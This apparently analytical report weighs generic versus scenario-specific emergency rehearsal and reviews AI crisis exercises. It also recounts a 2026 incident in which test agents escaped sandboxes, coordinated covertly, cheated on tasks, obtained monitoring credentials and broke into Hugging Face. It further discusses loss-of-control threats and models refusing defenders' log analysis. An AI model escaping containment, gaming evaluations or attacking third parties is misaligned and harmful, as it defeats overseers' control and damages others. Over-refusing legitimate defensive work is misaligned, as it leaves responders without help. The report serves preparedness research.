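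Each additional feature doubles the number of scenarios, so five features give 32. Two values per feature are also crude, because "warning" could mean ten minutes or a month. Planners must also choose a particular event for each combination. When several events fit, Mengesha and colleagues choose the most severe, which is reasonable if the aim is to prepare for catastrophes but adds another bias.

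People also tend to prefer stories about a single dramatic event to ones about small changes that accumulate, according to research that Lempert and colleagues cite. Exercise designers have a practical reason to prefer dramatic events, since an explosion fits into a one-day exercise much more easily than a slow loss of nurses. Planners could counter this preference by making the speed of the event one of their features.

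### Grouping threats into families

Planners can also keep the number of scenarios manageable by grouping threats that call for similar responses and rehearsing a few from each group. The UK government's 2026 pandemic strategy groups diseases by five main routes of transmission. The Department of Health and Social Care is to adapt the respiratory plan for the other four routes in 2026. It might, for example, add insect control for diseases that insects carry, and measures against contaminated food and water for diseases that people catch by eating or drinking.

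Grouping diseases by transmission route works well because the routes are few and familiar, even if the next disease is unfamiliar. It also sits between generic and specific planning. The strategy's five goals, which include better surveillance and faster access to vaccines, apply to every route and align with World Health Organization guidance on the main components of a pandemic response. The plans for each route add measures that do little against diseases spread by some of the other routes, as masks do little against a disease spread by mosquito bites.

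But grouping diseases by how they spread would not have corrected Britain's earlier mistake. Influenza, SARS and COVID-19 can all spread through the air, so planners might still have chosen influenza to represent all three.

Davis describes the same difficulty in military planning. He imagines 30 scenarios that fall neatly into three groups, so that planners need to test their forces against only one from each. In practice, he writes, the groups depend on the planners' objectives and on the options they are comparing. Officials deciding how many masks to buy can group influenza with SARS, but they need to separate the two when deciding whether to invest in contact tracing, because people with influenza often infect others before they feel ill.

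Planners should therefore rehearse at least two threats from the same family that differ in a way that affects the decision. For respiratory diseases, one exercise could use a virus that spreads only from people with symptoms, and another could use one that spreads before symptoms appear. Families are harder to define when threats have no equivalent to a known list of transmission routes, and planners may discover only during an emergency that two threats they had grouped together need different responses.

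### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose planners have listed three possible events, A, B and C, and know that something else, D, might happen instead. They compare four programmes, the last three of which cost the same. Each score is the harm that responders would prevent, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Programme | A | B | C | D (unlisted) | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
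| No rehearsal | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Rehearse only A | 90 | 35 | 35 | 20 | 30 |
| Generic practice only | 55 | 55 | 55 | 50 | 35 |
| Generic practice plus short, varied scenarios | 70 | 65 | 65 | 45 | 20 |

Rehearsing only A works very well if A happens, but if D happens, responders do worse than with no rehearsal because they follow the script for A. Generic practice helps about equally in every scenario. The mixed programme helps somewhat less than rehearsing only A if A happens, and slightly less than generic practice if D happens.

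The mixed programme's regret in A is 20, which is the best available score of 90 minus its own score of 70. Its regret is 0 in B and C, where it is the best programme, and 5 in D. Its maximum regret is therefore 20, the lowest of the four programmes.

The planners can also ask how likely A would have to be to justify rehearsing nothing else. Let *p* be the probability of A, and suppose that B, C and D are equally likely. The average scores are then:

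- Only A: 90*p* + (35 + 35 + 20)(1 − *p*)/3 = 30 + 60*p*
- Mixed: 70*p* + (65 + 65 + 45)(1 − *p*)/3 ≈ 58.3 + 11.7*p*

Rehearsing only A has the best average when *p*, the probability of A, is above about 0.59. Planners who think A is only slightly more likely than not should therefore still choose the mixed programme.

A similar calculation shows when generic practice is best. Let *q* be the probability of D, and suppose that A, B and C are equally likely. Generic practice then averages 55 − 5*q*, and the mixed programme averages about 66.7 − 21.7*q*. Generic practice scores higher only if *q* is above 70 per cent, so planners would have to be fairly sure that their list had missed the real event.

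These conclusions depend on the invented scores, some of which matter much more than others:

| Changed assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Rehearsing only A scores 30 in D instead of 20, so the wrong script does no harm | It wins above 56% for A instead of 59% |
| Rehearsing only A scores 75 in A instead of 90 | It wins only above 85% for A |
| The mixed programme scores 55 in A instead of 70 | Rehearsing only A has the lowest maximum regret, and wins above 45% for A |
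| The mixed programme scores 35 in D instead of 45 | Generic practice wins above 44% for D instead of 70% |
| The mixed programme scores 50 in D instead of 45 | Generic practice never has a better average |

The harm from following the wrong script hardly affects the result. The result depends far more on how much detailed practice adds when the planners have guessed correctly, and on how much of this benefit short, varied scenarios can preserve. There is little evidence about how much they preserve. The experiment with pilots did not test whether those with varied practice performed worse in the exact situations that the other group had repeated. Organisers could test this by giving two teams the same amount of practice and comparing them on an event that only one team had rehearsed in detail.

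### When maximum regret misleads

Maximum regret also depends on which programmes the planners compare. If they add a programme that rehearses only B, with scores of 35, 90, 35 and 20, the best score in B rises from 65 to 90. The maximum regret of rehearsing only A then rises from 30 to 55, although its own scores have not changed. The statistician L. J. Savage proposed choosing the plan whose maximum regret is lowest. Lempert and colleagues mention other problems with this rule, such as the excessive weight it can give to a very unlikely disaster. They therefore look at regret across many futures and examine the worst cases separately.

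Relative regret can give a different ranking. It divides the regret by the best available score, so losing 30 points matters more when the best programme scores 50 than when it scores 90. The maximum relative regret is about 22 per cent for the mixed programme, 39 per cent for generic practice and 60 per cent for rehearsing only A. The mixed programme still ranks first, but generic practice now ranks above rehearsing only A.

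If an opponent can find out what responders have practised and then choose the event, planners should compare each programme's lowest score. If the opponent can choose only among A, B and C, the lowest score is 65 for the mixed programme and 55 for generic practice. If the opponent can also think of D, generic practice is slightly better, with a lowest score of 50 against 45. Keeping the scenarios secret could therefore be useful in preparing for terrorism, but not for earthquakes.

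Davis argues that some conflicts are unlikely because the United States can deal with them, so planners who cut that ability because a conflict seems unlikely may make it more likely. A city could make the same mistake if it stopped practising for attacks on its stadium because nobody had attempted one, although exercises probably deter attackers less than visible guards do.

Real programmes also differ in cost. Davis illustrates how planners might rank options by effectiveness per dollar. In his example, a $250 million standing headquarters for joint operations, which mainly improves coordination, ranks well above a $600 million fighter squadron. Davis invented the figures, so the ranking is not evidence that coordination is the better investment. He thinks there is no rigorous way to compare spending on different missions and that leaders have to use judgement. In emergency planning, a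 cheap series of tabletop exercises could be a better choice than a national exercise even if the national exercise taught more.

### Whether an unweighted list hides probabilities

Critics can object that planners who refuse to assign probabilities assign them anyway when they choose which scenarios to list. In the invented example, the mixed programme has the best average if A, B, C and D count equally, with about 61 points against 45 for rehearsing only A. If the planners are worried about A, they might write five versions of it, with each programme scoring the same on every version as it did on A. Five of the eight scenarios are then versions of A, and rehearsing only A averages 67.5 points against about 65.6 for the mixed programme. By counting all eight equally, the planners have in effect given A a probability of 62.5 per cent.

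The National Planning Scenarios have this problem if officials count how many of them require a capability. Terrorism would receive 80 per cent of the weight, however probable the officials thought it was. Declaring the features in advance helps, but does not remove the problem. In the river city's eight scenarios, a bomb threat at the stadium counts as much as a flood, and a planner who added a feature that applied only to attacks would create more attack scenarios. Even deciding that a future is plausible enough to include is a judgement about probability. Lempert and colleagues started with 5,000 futures and discarded more than half because their projected populations in 2050 were outside a range the researchers considered plausible.

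Mengesha and colleagues can reply that any list contains some bias, and that declaring the features at least lets critics see the bias and suggest other features. Planners who want to include a forecast can add weights later and check whether the result changes. This approach is better than an unexplained list, but a government that funds whichever capability helps in the most scenarios is still weighting the scenarios equally.

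The objection has less force if planners use scenarios to look for failures instead of counting successes. Listing A five times does not change any programme's maximum regret. The 59 per cent threshold does not depend on the number of versions either, and it makes the necessary judgement about probability explicit. Critics who think A is more likely than that can give their reasons. Planners could still miss a failure because they left the relevant event off the list, which is why Lempert and colleagues invite people with different views to propose surprises.

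Planners can also revise their choice as they learn more. In Assumption-Based Planning, a method described by Lempert and colleagues, planners decide beforehand which observations, or signposts, would lead them to change strategy. In the invented example, planners could run the mixed programme until they saw a signpost and concluded from it that A's probability had risen above 59 per cent, and then rehearse A in detail. This works only if the signpost appears early enough for organisers to prepare a detailed exercise, which can take weeks, as it did for Hurricane Pam.

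## AI crisis exercises held so far and what they assumed

The Hurricane Pam exercise lasted about a week, but exercises on AI crises have been much shorter. RAND's take two hours, and a US government tabletop in 2024 took four. These AI exercises each begin with a single emergency. In two well-known games, Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's tabletop, players instead act out the race to build advanced AI, so these games are closer to strategy wargames than to emergency exercises.

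### RAND's "day after" exercises

RAND's series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Usually, 10 to 16 participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Participants do not have to prepare, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. It has run hundreds of these simulations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

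*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One group was all officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts, most of them junior.

In the first turn, participants learn that a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The group discusses what to recommend to the president. The second turn is set a week later, when participants learn that the attackers are AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories.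 They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

RAND had note-takers record which questions participants struggled with and which plans and capabilities they wished they had, but it did not score the groups. This is a sensible way to explore an unfamiliar problem, though it cannot show whether a group responded well or whether practice would improve its response.

The groups' recommendations depended mostly on who they thought was responsible. If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks, which a government could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

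Participants therefore also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would be worth taking whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps are better described as low-regret, since isolating a data centre that had not been compromised could needlessly disrupt a hospital.

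All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines selectively but doubted that the government could. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, and the government would have needed help from the companies that built and ran them, and some of those companies were abroad. An exercise about an ordinary computer virus might have exposed the same gap.

The groups also recommended large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society, but participants in only one of the four pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks needed for this. A flood can cut telephone lines, but the agents could also listen to calls and send false orders. All-hazards exercises practise communication as a general function, but this particular hazard could make the usual way of communicating dangerous.

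RAND has used the same format for other events. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus that causes a global pandemic. An earlier paper, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers a scenario called Two Moonshots.

Smith and colleagues plan to compare results between scenarios and look for capabilities that participants want in several of them. This could help settle how much AI emergencies have in common. If groups facing a virus and groups facing rogue agents both ask for secure communications, planners have a reason to practise those first. But the comparison would be based on what participants asked for in a two-hour discussion, which may include things that would not help.

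RAND also plans to repeat Robot Insurgency with one change, such as letting participants trace the attack quickly. If their recommendations then agree more often, that would suggest that tracing attacks is worth paying for.

### Government exercises with AI companies

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first AI tabletop exercise in June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from the US government, foreign governments and companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). They worked on how the government and companies could share information about threats they were already seeing.

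Participants in CISA's exercise mainly practised coordination. CISA kept the simulated incident secret, as organisers of such exercises usually do, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly participants recognised it or who was in charge. Secrecy is reasonable when an exercise might reveal weaknesses to attackers, but it prevents other organisations from learning from the result.

In April 2026 the US Army held its second AI tabletop exercise, with senior executives from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several cybersecurity companies. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), the purpose was to advise the Army on where to invest in automated defences. The exercise was therefore closer to a consultation than a rehearsal, although it did allow the executives and officers to meet each other.

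The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. Participants considered several possible futures for AI. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start work immediately on the most challenging ones, but calls its findings preliminary. Covering several futures in one day leaves little time to practise a response to any of them, though the format suits officials who have not yet decided what to rehearse.

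Each of RAND's exercises presented participants with a particular crisis and asked them for high-level advice. The organisers of these exercises did not report measuring how well anyone carried out a task, which FEMA's evaluators do when they time a flood alert.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software. It ran the tests in computing environments that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Agents running on these models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

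METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

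Many of the agents using the board had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. In its technical report, OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers. In both accounts, no person had ordered an attack, and the agents had no grievance against Hugging Face.

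OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble for weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What staff at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
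| 4 to 5 July | Heavy activity by agents crashed a shared software service, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it with new protections and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests and, the next day, connected them to Hugging Face |

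The rebuild wiped the message board, but agents set up a new one on 8 July. They got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and had copied private code by early 13 July, about 44 hours later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI acknowledges in hindsight that some of them could have led to an earlier response. But its staff were used to agents cheating, mostly by looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code, and stopping a test at every sign of cheating would have meant stopping a great many tests.

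### Who noticed and who coordinated

Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. An automated system that uses AI to sort security alerts flagged signs of an intrusion. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but said it did not know which model was behind the attack (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It also reported the attack to law enforcement.

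The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. When they warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the source by comparing what they had found. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the following day.

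Much less is publicly known about the government's part. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after the FBI had been notified. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) wrote on 29 July that it was still unclear what had happened inside the federal government, and the FBI declined to comment. Neither company's account of those days mentions an agency coordinating the response, though one may have.

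METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident, and OpenAI's technical report does not explain why on-call staff thought on 27 June that the test could continue. OpenAI had sent people to CISA's tabletop exercise in 2024 and the Army's in April 2026, but its account of the response mentions neither, so it is impossible to tell whether the exercises helped.

### How the incident compares with Robot Insurgency

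Robot Insurgency is the best exercise to compare with the break-in because RAND published its scenario in detail and the scenario also involved agents that nobody controlled.

| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Deaths and wide disruption made the emergency obvious at once | Signs appeared from May, and OpenAI understood them on 20 July |
| Authority | The president, advised by a committee | Staff and managers at two companies |
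| Speed | A week between the two meetings | About 44 hours from the first access to Hugging Face's production systems to the copying of private code |
| Trust in AI and other tools | Participants wanted AI for defence, and one group doubted its communications | Commercial AI models refused much of Hugging Face's work, and agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring |
| Ending | Play stopped after the second turn, with agents still spreading | The attack on Hugging Face ended by 13 July, but OpenAI was still finding and shutting down related models on 29 July |

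Participants in RAND's exercise asked for ways to find out who owned a group of AI agents and whether an attack was deliberate or accidental, both of which Hugging Face later needed to know. But an expert told them the answer at the start of the second turn, so they did not practise finding it. Nothing in the script indicated that the owner might be a company that had not noticed its agents were missing.

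The exercise also skipped the period in which OpenAI's staff made their most important mistakes. Its scenario already had 26 deaths, so participants did not have to decide whether there was an emergency. In the OpenAI incident, an on-call responder had to decide on 27 June whether odd behaviour in a test was serious enough to stop the test. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) likewise leaves detection out of its framework for responding to AI systems that escape control. This is a reasonable way to limit a paper's scope, but if plans and exercises all start after detection, they leave the hardest part, recognising the emergency, to on-call staff.

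Latchmanan criticises military exercises for assuming that crises come one at a time, can be recognised and end on schedule. The same criticism applies to AI crisis exercises. On 19 July an alert revealed an intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems. The company was still dealing with that intrusion on 20 July when it discovered its connection to the attack on Hugging Face.

This evidence does not justify calling Robot Insurgency a failure. RAND designed it for a president's advisers in a national disaster, whereas the break-in killed nobody and may never have needed their attention. The break-in is a better test of exercises' assumptions about how a crisis begins than of what participants would advise once thousands of machines were out of control. It is also a single case, although Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

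### Whether general or specific practice would have helped

OpenAI's responders made different kinds of mistake on 27 June and 5 July. On 27 June they had the main facts. They knew that agents were communicating through a message board and using a shared service to move through the network, but they did not treat this as a reason to stop. To judge the danger, they would have needed to know how agents behave when they can share discoveries. A general exercise on command and information-sharing would probably not have taught them such specialised knowledge about this hazard.

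The problem on 5 July was communication. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, though a team had seen agents using one in May and on-call staff had identified one eight days earlier. So the leaders treated the outage as a security fault they could repair. An exercise on almost any subject could have tested whether one team's report reached the next responders.

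CISA's tabletop exercise had practised sharing information between companies and governments. Once OpenAI's staff suspected a connection in July, they and Hugging Face established it within a day. Information moved more slowly between teams inside OpenAI. Executives who had met their counterparts at other companies could still have been unaware of what their own research staff had seen.

OpenAI has since begun to address both problems. It is adding a protocol for misbehaving models to its existing response plan, which will list the signs that should trigger a report to more senior staff and the teams that must take part. The protocol is also meant to settle who can pause or end a test. OpenAI wrote that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This may be why responders on 27 June thought a test was behaving oddly and did not recognise that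 the company was losing control of its agents.

Hugging Face also ran into a problem that a more realistic exercise could have exposed. Its staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. They first tried commercial models, which turned out to be Anthropic's, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The staff switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours what they estimated would usually take days.

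Participants in all four Robot Insurgency runs wanted AI for cyber defence, but in a tabletop exercise they could assume it would cooperate. Hugging Face's staff discovered that the models might not cooperate because they had to use them. Other defenders could test their usual AI model by giving it a log from an old attack and asking it to reconstruct what happened.

The attack on Hugging Face also took place largely over a weekend. Afterwards, the company changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day. An exercise that starts at an agreed time on a weekday cannot test whether a weekend alert would reach someone that quickly, whatever scenario it uses.

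### Companies rehearse the aftermath

Axios reported in October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). The executives thought the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water, according to the extract in Political Wire (*AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt*, 2026).

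A cyberattack is a reasonable guess three months after OpenAI's agents carried one out, but it resembles the last emergency, and the Robot Insurgency and Army exercises had already concentrated on cyberattacks. Among the exercises whose scenarios are public, only RAND's pandemic scenario starts with a clearly different event. None of these scenarios starts with a government stealing a rival's model or a small group using AI to seize power, two of the dangers that might arise in the AI critical period.

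Some of the executives' preparation could still be useful even if they have prepared for the wrong disaster. After an AI-designed epidemic, they would also have to explain their part in it, answer questions from Congress and decide whether to keep their models running. But a rehearsal that focuses on public anger may give them little practice in stopping the event that caused the anger.

The companies' interests may also conflict with the wider response. Investigators need a company to share embarrassing evidence quickly, while its lawyers may want to limit what it reveals. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that, when drafting and redacting their report, they considered how to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. Five weeks after disclosing its role, it received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney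 general. Executives rehearsing the day after a disaster could practise deciding what evidence to share with investigators when it may later appear in court.

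## What a rehearsal programme for an AI critical period would contain

In an AI emergency, a company and a government would have to decide what evidence to share. They might also have to cut off a model that customers are using, warn hospitals, or ask a rival country for help. Organisers don't have time to rehearse every task, so they need to know which tasks most AI emergencies would involve and which could decide the outcome.

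### Which capabilities a government would need

Mengesha and colleagues looked for an answer by comparing government capabilities with a library of scenarios. They chose four threats and, for each one, three features with two possible values:

| Threat | Features that vary |
|---|---|
| AI systems escape human control | Is the technology in a few hands or many? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
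| AI concentrates power | Does anyone intend the outcome? Does the user have the authority to use AI this way? Does a person approve the decisive action? |
| AI contributes to a biological disaster | Does anyone intend it? Does the user have the authority? Is the technology in a few hands or many? |
| AI contributes to a cyberattack | Does anyone intend it? Is the technology in a few hands or many? Does a person approve the decisive action? |

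Eight combinations for each threat would make 32 scenarios. The paper puts the library at 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations seem to have no scenario.

The researchers listed 65 capabilities, such as containing a deployed model, but had time to rate only 13. For each scenario, they judged whether it called for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also judged how much the capability would help and how much harm it would do. Then they applied five rules that a government might use to set priorities:

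| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | It helps at least partly and the response would fail without it |
| Worst case | It passes the "no substitute" rule in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

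Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of these rules. Under the "decisive only" rule, containing a deployed model ranked highest of all the capabilities, meeting the rule in nine of the library's 28 scenarios (32 per cent). Mobilising institutions met it in one (4 per cent).

This suggests that most AI emergencies would require coordination, but that coordination would seldom be enough to end them. Assembling ministers within an hour is useful only if they can then order something that works. The researchers rated each capability as if the later steps it leads to were already in place, so they assumed that somebody could contain the model once institutions had mobilised. They still rarely rated mobilisation as decisive, which makes the result somewhat more convincing.

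Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, whereas biological scenarios needed few. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the capabilities may in effect have none, because any gap could make the response fail. That conclusion is probably too strong, because 12 is the highest count for any scenario and the raters also counted a capability as necessary if other essential measures depended on it. A partial response might still gain time or save some people, which a yes-or-no rating cannot capture.

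The researchers thought governments could improvise more in biological and cyber emergencies, where existing agencies could do part of the work, than in the other two kinds. They found no capability indispensable in the scenario "Winning the AGI Race". They suggested that their list may have a gap, or that the scenario does not call for an emergency response. If it does not, an emergency exercise is the wrong way to prepare for it.

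All these results come from one small team, which rated each case at most twice and calls its numbers illustrative. If the raters had judged mobilisation decisive in one more scenario, its share would have doubled. The 52 unrated capabilities could include several that matter more than containment. Rating all 65 against 28 scenarios even once would take 1,820 assessments, most of them about situations no government has faced. The pilot is a reason to practise both coordination and containment, but organisers can't use it to decide how much time to spend on each.

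Mengesha and colleagues would start with coordination because it is cheap. They want governments to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check who at AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators would take part in the response.

### The case for detailed plans

Other researchers want governments to prepare for particular AI crises in much more detail. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government could run a single national project to build AGI, without taking a position on whether it should. She proposes a separate office that would plan for five crises:

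- The project pauses because its own technology has become too dangerous.
- A nuclear-armed rival threatens war to stop the project.
- China achieves AGI first, or is about to.
- A foreign state steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
- Insiders use AI to seize power.

She wants these plans to be about as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the general American plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003.

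Her procedure for pausing the project shows why detail can matter. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could have a training run stopped by contacting one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have an hour to justify the pause to the compliance and risk teams, and a credible threat would reach the project's board within several more hours. The president could also order a pause, but only through the designated person, because the data centre would have no outside connection. A general exercise on command would probably not reveal that a presidential order depends on one person inside the project, and officials could hardly set up the whole arrangement during an emergency.

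However, her five crises depend on a future in which one American project has China as its main rival. If several companies were building AGI instead, officials would have to rewrite much of the plan. Nuclear planners also knew what their own weapons could do, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do by the time someone steals it.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) make a narrower argument in their RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and they want AI developers to set out steps for escalation and practise them regularly. They warn that ordinary cybersecurity tools may not contain an advanced AI system, and that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. These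 warnings are a good reason to prepare for loss of control specifically, but the researchers also want containment measures to be flexible, so they are not asking for a fixed script.

Different kinds of loss of control may require opposite habits. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, for accidents in which several AI systems interact harmfully. Operators can reset the breakers quickly. But a system that deliberately resists control might leave dormant copies on other machines, so responders would have to remove the threat before lifting any restrictions. Staff who had practised only the quick reset could end the response too early.

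The best argument against scenario-specific exercises is that even the most likely scenario will probably not happen as written. Mengesha and colleagues therefore consider it unwise to invest in capabilities that serve only one scenario. RAND research on how professionals handle surprise gives this some support. People who work in highly chaotic settings, such as behind enemy lines, find it almost impossible to plan for specific surprises, so they practise a general-purpose framework instead. In operating rooms, which are moderately chaotic, staff combine checklists with basic frameworks. The research describes what these professionals do but does not show that their methods work better than the alternatives.

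Several proposals fall between these positions. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used three specific risk scenarios to examine the US government's general ability to detect and respond to AI threats. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, thinks complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis. It wants international institutions to have tools ready for particular situations, including draft commitments that states could adopt quickly.

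Planners can apply the same idea to rehearsals by writing out every step for pausing a model or notifying another government, without specifying which event will require it. Hastings-Woodhouse's pause procedure would be useful after a theft, a cyberattack or a failed safety test, whereas her plan for the hours after China achieves AGI would apply only to that event.

### What AI emergencies share with other emergencies

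China's government has already put AI on the same list as other hazards. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 names AI security incidents beside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The argument for all-hazards preparation assumes that these emergencies make many of the same demands on responders. For AI, this is plausible for at least the following tasks:

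- telling people at risk what to do
- keeping one record of the facts and marking what is uncertain
- finding out who can make a decision, and reaching that person
- deciding which organisation gets scarce specialists first
- handing over to a new shift without losing information
- keeping hospitals, water and payments running.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) provides a small piece of evidence from exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. It reports that senior officials found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings. A flood warning is likewise more useful when it tells residents where they will be safe.

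### Where the comparison may fail

AI emergencies could also differ from floods and earthquakes in ways that make general practice less useful. First, private companies hold many of the controls. A city can usually close its own roads but may need a company's engineers to switch off a model. In the European exercises, criminals exploited a fictional model that the government had publicly backed and funded. The officials could not reliably assess the model themselves and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. In the second turn, they faced an equally capable open-weight model, and their influence over the first developer no longer helped.

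Reporting laws solve only part of this problem. California and the EU already require companies to report AI incidents, and New York will from January 2027. But The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, points out that no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Officials could receive a report on time and still not know who should act on it.

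The evidence may also be technical and disputed. The first sign that an AI system is deceiving its operators might be a few lines in a log, which are harder to recognise than a flooded street. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warn that officials have no workable shared definition of loss of control, and could therefore miss early signs or raise the alarm over minor faults. The European officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Further tests might not settle such a debate, because models may behave differently during testing.

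Responders may depend on the kind of system that is causing the emergency, as Hugging Face did in July. A power cut can also disable equipment that responders need, but an AI model could give them plausible false answers, which would be harder to notice than a dead telephone or a model's refusal to help. The danger of being misled is more speculative than the others.

Finally, events may move faster than officials can meet. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of several Hugging Face computing clusters in under 13 hours, according to Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. That could have happened between two meetings of a committee that met once a day. The main shock of an earthquake is over before officials meet, but AI agents can keep acting and change their methods during the meeting. The European officials also found international negotiations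 too slow for the crisis.

Most of these problems already occur in cyberattacks. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) compared cyberattacks with natural hazards, terrorism and public health emergencies. It found that major cyberattacks rarely come with a warning and often begin like routine ones. The American response depends largely on voluntary cooperation, and companies may withhold information for fear of lawsuits or damage to their reputation.

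Organisers of AI exercises can therefore probably learn more from cyberattacks than from floods. Practising record-keeping and shift handovers for almost any emergency should help in an AI emergency, but practising how to assess the danger and find the right authority is less likely to help unless AI researchers and company lawyers took part.

### A one-year programme for a government and a laboratory

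The following programme is untested and inferred from evidence about other emergencies and a few AI incidents. It is for one national government and one AI laboratory that has agreed to take part. Curi reported that executives already rehearse for the public anger that might follow a disaster, so this programme concentrates on recognising and stopping an emergency.

| Part | Time | What participants do | What evaluators record |
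|---|---|---|---|
| Generic core | Half an hour every month, at varying times | Pass on a strange report until it reaches someone who can act | Minutes taken and facts lost on the way |
| Varied scenarios | Two hours each in February, March, May, July and September | Discuss five different emergencies | Powers and information that participants lack |
| Technical drills | Four hours each in April, August and October | Judge warning signs, cut off a model, and work without AI | Errors, and time to finish |
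| Unannounced test | Three hours in November | Respond to an unfamiliar event | Time until both organisations have the same facts |
| Repairs | June and December | Fix what went wrong and try it again | Share of problems fixed |

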